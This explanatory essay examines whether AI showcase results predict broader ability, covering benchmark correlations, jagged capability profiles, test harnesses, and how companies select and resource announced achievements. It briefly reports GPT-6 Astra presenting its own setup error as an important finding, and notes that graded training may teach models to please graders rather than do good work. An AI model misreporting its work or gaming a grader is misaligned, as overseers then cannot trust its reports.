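These professionals misjudged how much AI was helping with their own work, which doesn't show that an evaluator or an intelligence analyst would infer too much from a famous proof. People in those jobs can run many tests and argue over the results with colleagues, so they are better protected against that mistake than someone who sees a single answer in an online survey. But they often have to judge abilities that nobody can test directly, which forces them to generalise from other evidence.

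### What would settle the question

No one in these experiments saw a showcase achievement. The most difficult problems in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments came from high-school tests and were far easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis. A spectacular result might impress people far more, or they might dismiss it as irrelevant to office work. Similarly, BERT predicted that a right answer about a television sitcom would probably not change how well people expected an AI to do on basic arithmetic.

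A better experiment would use several current models and perhaps 50 tasks from the assessors' own work, including many that people find easy. The researchers would run every model on each task enough times to estimate its success rate reliably. They would then randomly assign assessors to read about a model's showcase achievement, an ordinary success, a conspicuous failure or nothing, and ask them to predict the model's performance on each task.

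The experiment needs the group that read nothing because people may expect too much of AI on simple tasks before they see any results. If the showcase pushed the average prediction further above the model's real average, it would have made people overrate the system as a whole. If it brought the average prediction closer to the real average but made predictions worse on the model's weakest tasks, people would be overlooking its specific weaknesses. If a failure distorted the average prediction more than a showcase did, that would favor the view that underrating is the bigger worry.

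The experiment needs several models because a proof might be good evidence about one system's other abilities but poor evidence about another's. It should also include professional evaluators, who would judge the models both before and after running ten tests of their own, because an error that disappears after ten tests matters much less for a safety assessment than for a headline.

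## Whether strength at one task predicts strength at others

On the school problems that Dreyfuss and Raux gave it, ChatGPT could solve a hard problem and still fail an easy one. Across many models and many kinds of test, though, a model that scores high on one benchmark usually scores high on the others. Both findings are right, because they answer different questions. An assessor who has just heard about a solved conjecture needs to know whether they are asking if the system will succeed at a particular task or how it compares with other models.

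### One factor behind many scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single underlying ability was responsible. A *general factor* is the statistical version of this idea: one dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Researchers look for it in AI results roughly as follows:

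1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Put the columns on a common scale by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation.
3. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.
4. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. Statisticians call this the first principal component, and its share of the total variation shows how well one number can replace all the scores.
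5. Subtract what that number predicts, and look for patterns in the remainder.

In collections of human tests, the first component usually explains 40% to 60% of the variation.

Epoch AI calculated the correlations for about 15 AI benchmarks, using the models' rank order on each. The median was 0.73. The subject made little difference, since benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, had a median correlation of 0.79, and those in different categories 0.68. If every pair of 15 benchmarks correlated at exactly 0.73, the first component would explain

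(1 + 14 × 0.73) ÷ 15 = 75%

of the variation, well above the human figure. On this evidence AI models have a stronger general factor than people do, which is not what the word "jagged" would lead anyone to expect.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* again found that a single dimension reproduced most of the scores. The main pattern left over was typical of Anthropic's Claude models, hence the title. Later results suggest that such leftovers are more than noise. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra led overall but trailed an Anthropic model on software engineering. In November 2026, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first on their 206 tasks from 11 fields but was bad at software engineering. The two sets of tests come from different organisations, so a fluke in one is an unlikely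 explanation.

In 2023 Burnell and colleagues extracted three factors from language models' scores (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one. The number depends partly on which models and tests are included. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used a stricter method, confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies a structure in advance and checks how well it fits. Using data on more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, they found that the benchmarks were more closely related than the usual way of reporting them implies. They also found that some questions go together for reasons other than the ability under test, as two questions about the same passage might, so a leaderboard with thousands of such questions is less informative than its length suggests.

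### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension explains most of the variation, it makes sense to give each model a single number. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count. Few models have been tested on all of them, and old benchmarks can't distinguish new models once they all get nearly full marks. The index therefore relies on models that have been tested on more than one benchmark. If models A and B have both been tested on one benchmark, and B and C on a harder one, B's results make it possible to compare A with C.

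In simplified form, the calculation behind the index assumes that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

where each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which says how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that fit all the known scores best. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. There is no maximum.

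A model with a capability of 150 and a slope of 0.1 (an invented figure) should score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 140 and 27% on one of difficulty 160. If it scores only 5% on the harder benchmark, it has a 22-point trough there. The formula therefore lets us measure how much worse a system does on a benchmark than its other results suggest.

The index correlates well with the individual benchmarks, with a median correlation of 0.90, although the lowest is 0.46. Some of this agreement is automatic because the index includes those benchmarks. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field. DeepMind's Go program would have been an extreme case. An assessor should therefore find out whether a general-purpose model produced a showcase result before generalising from it.

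### High correlation, unhuman profile

Suppose model X scores 90 in mathematics and 30 at reading clocks, and a better model, Y, scores 95 and 40. If other models lie on the same line, gaining two points on clocks for every point in mathematics, the correlation is 1 and a model's mathematics score perfectly predicts its clock score. But neither X nor Y can reliably read a clock. Nearly any person who scored 95 in mathematics would score close to 100 on clocks, so an assessor who relied on experience with people would overestimate Y's clock score by almost 60 points.

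Factor analysis can't detect a weakness like this if all the models share it, because the second step subtracts each benchmark's average. If every model lost 20 points on clock reading, none of the correlations would change. The index would also miss the loss, because it would assign the clock test a higher difficulty. It measures difficulty for AI models, and some tests that are hard for them are trivial for people. A strong general factor therefore supports the optimists' claim that AI abilities improve together, but it is not evidence against the sceptics' claim that AI systems lack abilities a person with the same peak performance would have.

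The correlations also depend heavily on which models are compared. METR's time-horizon test, which measures how long a task a model can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Epoch AI points out that models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. A test run only on recent models may rank them differently from other tests.

A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each score is the sum of general capability and something specific to the benchmark. If s is the spread of general capability among the models, measured in units of the spread of the specific part, then

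correlation = s² ÷ (s² + 1)

When s² is 2.7, the correlation is 0.73, as in Epoch AI's data. Restricting the comparison to models whose general capability varies a third as much, such as one season's leading releases, reduces s² to 0.3 and the correlation to 0.23, even though the models' abilities are unchanged.

Sceptics and optimists can therefore each cite a correct correlation. Solving a conjecture is good evidence that a system belongs to the newest generation, which is better than earlier ones at nearly everything. But it is weak evidence about which current model will do a given job best, and the correlation alone can't show whether any of them does it well enough.

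### The same problem with different numbers

If a person can solve a problem once, we expect them to solve it again with different numbers. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this is true of AI. In its "Alice in Wonderland" problem, the model is told how many brothers and sisters Alice has and must say how many sisters each of her brothers has. If she has three brothers and six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is also their sister.

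The researchers wrote four versions of the question that differed only in the numbers, none above seven, and gave each version to each model at least 30 times. GPT-4 tried each version 60 times. It got one right almost every time and another wrong almost every time, a difference that chance can't explain.

They then checked whether the models had trouble with some basic step. They kept the same opening but asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are altogether. The last question has the same answer as the original, the number of sisters plus one. The models answered all of these reliably whatever the numbers. So they could read the question, add, and count Alice as a girl, but whether they combined these steps correctly to find how many sisters her brother has depended on the numbers.

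An average score hides consistent failure on particular versions of a problem. A model that always solves two of four versions and never solves the other two scores 50%, and so does a model that solves each version half the time. A user could discover the second model's uncertainty by asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers. On the versions it fails, the first model would give the same wrong answer each time, and the user would probably believe it.

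Models trained to reason at length, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were right more often, but their accuracy still varied widely between versions of the problem. The researchers suspect that test questions had leaked into training data and made some models' benchmark scores look better than their abilities. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on problems of this kind, and it went from almost no correct answers to a strong score. This shows that leakage could produce such a result, but not how much it contributed to any particular model's scores.

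All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The next well-known example was a trick question. Metz reports that in late 2025 Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several leading chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. Walking is good advice for most 50-metre trips, but the chatbots evidently missed that he needed to get the car to the shop.

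In 2026, ChatGPT still had trouble with "cranberry" after it had mastered "strawberry". People went looking for failures like this, so the examples show that a model can succeed at one task and fail at a closely related one, but not how often this happens. If Mollick is right that the best models are no longer uneven in simple ways, changing the numbers in a school problem will soon reveal little about them, and testers will have to change harder material, such as the facts in a legal file.

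### Different kinds of mathematics

The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers looked for unevenness within mathematics, the field where AI has been most successful. He wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) in August, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. He called the results extraordinarily impressive but doubted that AI was better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics. If it were, he reasoned, its great advantage in speed would have produced many more results.

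He noticed that nearly all the most famous problems AI had solved by then, including the Jacobian and unit distance conjectures, had been settled by counterexamples. A counterexample is an object that disproves a proposed rule, as a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. AI might therefore be better at searching for strange objects than at building long proofs. Gowers pointed out that AI could also prove difficult statements, and that the theory lacked both a clear idea of what counts as a counterexample and a reason why AI should be especially good at finding them.

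"Counterexample" is hard to define precisely. In the 1930s Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, which means that the rule has no exceptions beyond some threshold. The opposite claim is that every threshold has an exception beyond it. Vinogradov refuted that claim by finding a threshold with no exceptions beyond it, so logically his theorem is a "counterexample". Gowers thinks this is obviously the wrong description, because all the work went into showing that an arbitrary large odd number is a sum of three primes, and the threshold was an afterthought. Whether a result counts as a counterexample therefore depends on which part of the proof was hard, and two mathematicians could classify the same list of AI results differently.

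The pattern Gowers observed didn't last long. By the end of November AI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, none of which is a counterexample in the ordinary sense. Gowers had predicted that his post would soon be interesting mainly as a record of early August. An assessor who had used his observation to predict what AI would do next would have been wrong within four months.

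Within mathematics, systems that were strong on one kind of problem soon became strong on another, which supports the optimists. But the evidence consists of announced successes. OpenAI's October model failed on about nine in ten of the problems it tried, and a list of solved problems can't show whether those failures have anything in common.

### Expert feats and ordinary work

Skill at one kind of mathematics could carry over to the rest of mathematics but not to office work. Epoch AI's test of its own regular work is useful here because the same models also appear on its index. In the October round, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% when graded on the points Epoch AI would use to judge an employee.

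Hong and colleagues describe one of the mistakes, which GPT-6 Astra made while running a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Avoiding this mistake does not take the kind of skill that proving a theorem does, but a researcher who made it would worry an employer. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style to follow, but it produced a cluttered chart where a staff designer drew a simple one. Its basic charts, however, were usually acceptable on the first try. The team removed basic charts from the test and now partly automates them.

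In November Hong tested newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied at the top of the index, but on Epoch AI's tasks Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%. A low correlation among top models would produce a 17-point gap like this, but with only 11 tasks, one model doing very badly on two or three could account for the whole difference. The models also shared some weaknesses on research tasks, where they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

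Judging research proposals may be a weakness that all the leading models share. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reran the test on three newer models, and two scored near chance while one scored below it. With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the apparent decline may be luck. The lack of clear improvement is harder to dismiss, because the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP came in the same months.

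*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the University of California, Berkeley, collected 1,490 tasks in 55 fields from more than 250 professionals, who mostly submitted projects they had already completed. One task is to move a running cheetah from one video into footage of a race, which requires tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours. The best agent, running on GPT-5.5, scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a well-known test of work done by typing commands, but below 50% on the easiest of the new tasks and below 10% on the hardest.

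These results are from June 2026 and predate GPT-6 Astra. The projects behind the drop from 82% are also hard, since many took professionals days or weeks, and they require an agent to click through specialist software as well as type commands. Kan and colleagues also object to the choice of fields, because they think a test of frontier models should concentrate on the work where they are worth their price instead of following the official list of occupations.

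Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *DAYJOB*, used more recent models on 130 long tasks in healthcare and finance. Claude Opus 5.5 did best and passed about 24% of its attempts in each field, and the median model configuration passed 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance. An attempt passes only if it meets every one of about 50 criteria. An agent that met each criterion 97% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only

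0.97^50 = 22%

of its attempts, so a pass rate of 24% may mean that the work was almost entirely right. Whether that is good enough depends on which criterion it missed. Finley and colleagues found agents that accepted a premise in the request although the records contradicted it, or took a wrong figure and carried it through an otherwise consistent analysis. Both errors would be hard to catch in a report that was correct in every other way.

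### A trough that disappeared in six months

In March 2026 ARC Prize, the non-profit organisation behind Chollet's puzzles, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and even the aim. Ordinary people can solve all of them. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the two models scored 0.43% and 0.18%. These results strongly support the sceptics, because the models could write software and solve competition mathematics but could not learn games that untrained people could.

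ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that by September the model had scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9% with another. With the second harness, on its highest reasoning setting, the model also learned quickly, needing fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage in learning speed because it thought an AI would have to explore much more before it understood a game.

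GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games faster than people do, but that was not enough to make it a competent research assistant. At Epoch AI, it mistook its own error for a discovery. ARC Prize doesn't describe the game result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format. Chollet said in April that AI has many skills and no general intelligence. The game result makes that claim harder to defend, since he designed the games to test the ability to pick up new skills. He could still reply that learning a game with a definite goal is one more skill.

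Progress on the tests has been very uneven, as the table shows. It gives the best result available before and after, with a few weeks to several months between them.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (best agent at release) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |
| Epoch AI's own work | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 82% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
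| Judging safety proposals (TASTE) | 60% (best model) | about 50% or less (three newer models) |

The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations. An AI system's score is the share of projects for which a client would accept its work as at least as good as a professional's. The scores in the table come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reports that the newer models also had better supporting software.

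Scores on three of the four tests rose, one of them very sharply, and TASTE didn't, so the abilities behind these tests don't all improve at the same rate, and the first row alone isn't enough to predict the others. This is compatible with a general factor, because the same improvement in a model can help performance on some tasks much more than on others. But an assessor who sees a sudden jump in one area can infer the likely direction of change elsewhere and very little about its size.

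### A puzzle solver that fails the easiest puzzles

A system can master a hard task without mastering the easy version of it. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) built such a system that is simple enough to explain.

The puzzle is a tray of 15 numbered tiles and one gap, in which the player slides tiles until they are in order. Bhatia invented a small language for it. Each sentence begins with 16 symbols for the starting position, then lists the number of each tile moved, and ends with a full stop when the puzzle is solved. He generated a million random starting positions, had an ordinary program solve them, and trained a small language model to predict the next symbol in the resulting sentences. The model uses the same kind of design as ChatGPT, but its training data contained no English.

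The system solved 99.9% of new random puzzles. Memorization can't explain this, since there are more than ten trillion possible positions and the training set covered about one in ten million of them. In 2,996 of 3,000 tests, it made exactly the same moves as the program that taught it would have.

Bhatia then gave the model a puzzle that was one move from finished. It made a few moves and then lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It did the same with a puzzle that was already solved. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

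The cause is the training data. A random position is nearly always thoroughly scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random puzzles will probably not include one that close. People start with easy puzzles and work up to hard ones, but this model trained almost entirely on hard ones.

Every solution passes through a position one move from the end, so the model had handled such positions a million times in training. But they had always appeared at the end of a long list of moves, never as the 16 symbols that open a sentence. The model had trouble because of how the position was presented, a difference that a person looking at the tray would not see.

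This is only a demonstration in a model with one skill and one source of data. Large language models learn from varied text that includes many easy problems, and their developers then train them further. Even so, the tasks that are easy for a model are the ones that resemble its training, which needn't be the ones people find easy. The advice to walk to the repair shop fits this explanation, since questions about short distances seldom include a reason to bring the car. The Alice problem also fits, although nobody has shown what in GPT-4's training made one set of numbers harder than another.

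### Bad set-ups and bad tests

Optimists can reply that many apparent weaknesses result from flaws in the test. The prompt may be poor, the model may lack a tool it would have in normal use, or the test may mark a correct answer wrong.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a model's score can depend on the harness used to test it. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Another harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. Changing only the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Even with reasoning switched off, the model scored 96.7% with the second harness, far above its best result with the standard one. Someone who had seen only the standard score might have concluded that the model couldn't solve a third of the games.

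The same change also misled people in the other direction. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison was with 62.7%. The improvement was still huge, but the headline exaggerated it.

Some benchmarks contain mistakes. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October, verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. A model that seems weak in a subject may have been given a flawed test.

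The reply works less well for the freelance projects. Epoch AI thought the first tests on the Remote Labor Index had probably understated what the models could do, but the top scores were still below 5% with better set-ups. The top score later rose to 15.8% with both new models and better software, and the published scores don't separate their effects.

Nezhurina and colleagues tried several kinds of prompt on the Alice problem, including one that told the model to think carefully, but performance still swung between the problem's four versions. An ambiguity in the story, such as whether Alice might have half-sisters, would affect all four versions equally, so it can't explain why a model solves one and not another. A missing tool isn't a convincing excuse for the failures in DAYJOB either, because the agent's files included the record that contradicted the request.

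Bhatia's puzzle solver shows why the two sides can disagree about the same failure. A user could get round the problem by thoroughly shuffling the nearly finished puzzle and letting the model start again. The model would then succeed 99.9% of the time. In that sense it can solve the puzzle, but only someone who already understood the weakness would think of doing this.

### The measurements that would decide it

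To generalise from a showcase, an assessor needs a correlation among models of about the same age, but Epoch AI's figure of 0.73 was not restricted in that way. Some of the benchmark pairs behind it were also compared using very few models, with a minimum of five. With five models, a measured correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true one from about −0.4 to 0.98. With 30 models, the range narrows to 0.50–0.86.

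Researchers could give 30 general-purpose models, released within a year of each other, tasks in research mathematics, school mathematics, office work like Epoch AI's and judgments like those in TASTE. That number is realistic, since Finley and colleagues tested 30 model configurations from 13 developers, though several configurations of the same model would count for less than separate models. Each task would come in several versions that differ only in irrelevant details, and each model would run with both a standard harness and the best one available. People who do such work for a living would attempt the same tasks.

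If the correlations were above about 0.7 and the models' profiles resembled those of people, assessors could rightly judge a model that solved a conjecture much as they would judge a colleague who did. If the correlations were high but the profiles were unlike those of people, as in the clock example, assessors would need a conversion table made from AI scores to predict other results from a showcase. If the correlations within a year were closer to 0.2, a buyer could learn almost nothing from a proof about how a model compares with its rivals at office work, and would have to test each one on the job.

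Testing a model on versions of a task that differ only in irrelevant details would show whether its score is reliable even for that task. If the results varied little between versions, the average would be a fair measure of the model's performance on the task. If they ranged from 0% to 100%, the average would be misleading even for that task, and correlations between such averages would be of little use to someone with one particular problem to solve.

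## How showcase results are chosen and produced, and what followed earlier ones

Correlations between tasks help an assessor interpret a result only if the result is a fair sample of the system's work, and a showcase achievement may not be. The developer may have picked it from many results, spent unusual amounts of money and expertise on it, or trained the system most heavily on that kind of task. Several earlier showcases are now old enough that assessors can partly judge how much this matters by comparing what people inferred from them with what happened next.

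### Which results a company announces

In July 2026 Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks found by its model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that should resist quantum computers. The other was on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) calls these the strongest attacks the company had found so far. It also reports weaker results on five other methods, including gains of less than tenfold on three. It doesn't give the number of methods Claude attacked without success. The cryptography blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) describes even the two featured results as "very different in quality".

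The HAWK result is impressive. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years. For its smallest version, Claude's attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. But a reader who took this result as typical of Claude's work on ciphers would expect too much of the next attempt, because Anthropic presented its best result first.

For its October release of mathematical results, OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) broke down the 372 successes out of about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counts 63% of the successes as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried. In an earlier announcement, OpenAI had reported a 45% success rate. Readers can therefore learn little from a success rate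 unless they also know how the company chose the problems.

At a success rate of 6%, someone with one particular open problem should expect the model to fail, which isn't clear from the headlines about hundreds of solutions. Most professional mathematicians would have solved none of these open problems, so the low rate doesn't mean the model is bad at mathematics.

### How much effort goes into one result

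In July 2025, as AI companies were announcing their results on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Terence Tao warned about comparing such results, because an AI system's apparent ability can vary enormously with the resources and help it gets. He imagined a team of students whose leader gives them several days instead of a few hours, lets them work together, and hands in only the best answer. Students who would not have won bronze under the normal rules, he wrote, might win gold this way.

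The effort behind recent results has varied just as much. OpenAI used 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). A single agent would need about a century to work that many hours. The table shows some smaller efforts.

| Result | AI work | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on HAWK | About 60 hours, roughly $100,000 | One researcher managed the project |
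| Attack on shortened AES | About a week, roughly $100,000 | One researcher built the software and sent a few prompts; two spent nearly a month checking the result |
| Computer-checked classification of finite simple groups | Dozens of agents for 24 days | Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents |
| Typical result in OpenAI's October release | About three hours, very roughly $100–$1,000 | Usually wrote one prompt |

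The researcher on the HAWK project knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Most of the researcher's advice was about how to keep track of ideas and which software to use. It mattered that several agents worked together, because one rejected the idea behind the attack as infeasible and another then made it work.

The AES attack needed a different kind of help. Claude at first concluded that nobody could improve on the existing attacks, and later tried to switch to another cipher. The researcher supplied no cryptography, but told it several times to keep going and look for something hard enough to publish. Claude then produced about a billion tokens of output and found the attack. Anyone who had asked once and accepted the answer would have concluded that the model couldn't do it. The published attack is good evidence of what Claude can do when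 someone keeps pushing it, but it doesn't show Claude's tendency to give up, which would matter in unsupervised work.

People contributed much more to the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and the classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's agents rewrote it as 43.1 million lines of Lean code.

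The agents had to do more than translate the proof. They and their directors resolved 34 notable problems with the published record, including one in the argument for a major theorem, and the work produced a new result in group theory. But the proof already existed, and people drew up the plan. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and shows the blueprint that the company gave the agents at the start. A manager could reasonably infer that AI agents can carry out a huge, well-specified job under skilled supervision. The project is much weaker evidence that the agents could have organised the job themselves.

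Concentrated effort doesn't fully explain showcase results. OpenAI said that most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, which Leech and colleagues think rules out swarms of thousands of agents. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution took about 17 attempts and cost very roughly $1,700 to $17,000, which many research groups could afford.

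OpenAI said that one of the most important results in the release, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it used far more computing. If other famous results did too, the achievements that attract the most attention are the least like what a customer will get from a prompt. They are still relevant to a safety assessor who wants to know what a company or government could do with the same model and a large budget.

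### Training where a computer can mark the answers

Developers teach models to reason largely by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. A common version works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
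3. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model sometimes solves, and a way to mark millions of attempts with little effort.

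Mathematics and programming meet both conditions. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training of this kind raised one of its models from 15.6% to 71% on the AIME mathematics competition. DeepSeek used much less of it on software engineering, because checking each attempt took too long, and reported no great improvement there over its previous model.

No program can grade a legal strategy or a research plan in the same way. Developers can use human graders, who are slow and expensive, or another AI model. In either case, the system may learn to produce work that the grader scores highly instead of good work.

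The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which more than 2,600 people have signed, objects to companies' using mathematical tasks to measure general reasoning. It says that automatic checking gives developers an effectively unlimited source of feedback in mathematics, and that it is an assumption that the resulting skills will extend to general reasoning. Kruer goes further and argues that companies can now teach a model almost any task with a clear measure of success, but that what the model learns carries over only to very similar tasks.

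Some direct evidence partly contradicts Kruer. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 open models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of those that had become good at mathematics had not improved much in other fields. The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other fields, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost earlier abilities.

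Whether a mathematical success indicates wider ability may therefore depend on how the developer produced it, and announcements seldom explain this in detail. The experiment used a fairly small model and benchmarks for other skills, so it can't show whether training on proofs makes a model better at running a project.

### Problems that the developer didn't choose

A team of mathematicians set up First Proof to test AI on research problems that AI companies had not chosen. The pilot round, in February 2026, showed how hard it is to enforce rules on the companies' internal efforts, which did far better than their public models. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* reports that OpenAI admitted its staff had sometimes suggested that a model retry strategies that had looked promising. The rules forbade such help.

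For the second batch, in June, the organisers accepted only publicly available models and paid experts to grade the answers. Only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to these conditions. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the best system solved six or seven of the ten problems, depending on whether borderline flaws are judged small or serious. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five.

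The winning system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, used the same ChatGPT model at its core. When that model got stuck, it could consult several others, including Claude and Gemini. So the setup around the model accounted for two extra solved problems, even in a test designed to be fair. Experts also had to separate the good answers from a great deal of worthless output the models produced.

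The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI's mathematical successes came only from lucky choices of problems. Outsiders chose these problems, and a publicly available model still solved nearly half of them. But with only ten problems, a score of six or seven is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 93%.

A larger count appeared in December. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. It found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Because the ranking was based on mathematicians' papers, no company could improve the figure by choosing easy or obscure problems.

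This is the best evidence against the charge of selection, at least within mathematics. It also rebuts a narrower version of the charge, the early suspicion discussed by Gowers that AI was mainly good at counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found that they made up 21% of the results in OpenAI's release, close to AI's share among the top 300.

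The count doesn't include how many attempts the 32 solutions took or how much they cost. Because every problem on the list is mathematical, we also can't tell from it whether mathematics was itself selected because the AI succeeded there. A company that had tried to automate law, nursing and mathematics and succeeded only in mathematics would have produced the same list.

### Deep Blue and Watson

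IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997 by 3½ games to 2½, having lost to him the year before. IBM had concentrated its effort on this one target. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 480 chips designed for chess, and it could examine well over 100 million positions a second. Grandmasters helped prepare its openings.

Deep Blue's victory was a sign of further progress in chess programs. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on an ordinary computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Deep Blue's win was a poor guide to progress outside chess, because most of what made the machine strong was useless for anything else. IBM retired Deep Blue after its match.

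Some people correctly saw that Deep Blue was narrow, but relied on that too much when predicting what other systems would do. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years, or even longer, for a computer to beat people at Go. Less than 20 years later, in 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with a method that relied on learning from games.

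IBM's next showcase led to a more expensive mistake. In February 2011, its Watson system beat two former champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and within days IBM announced plans to use it in medicine. This seemed reasonable, because doctors have to find relevant facts in a vast literature and Watson had just found facts faster than the best human players.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project to advise on cancer treatment, and put it on hold without using it to treat patients. Another product, Watson for Oncology, learned partly from hypothetical cases written by doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. In 2018 the health news site *STAT* reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations from Watson for Oncology. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health business.

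Not all of this was due to the system itself. The University of Texas auditors examined how MD Anderson had bought and paid for the project, and said they were not judging the technology. Watson also had some better results. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) found that its advice agreed with that of a specialist panel in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases in Bengaluru. But such agreement is of limited use to a hospital that already has specialists, and it fell well short of what IBM had promised.

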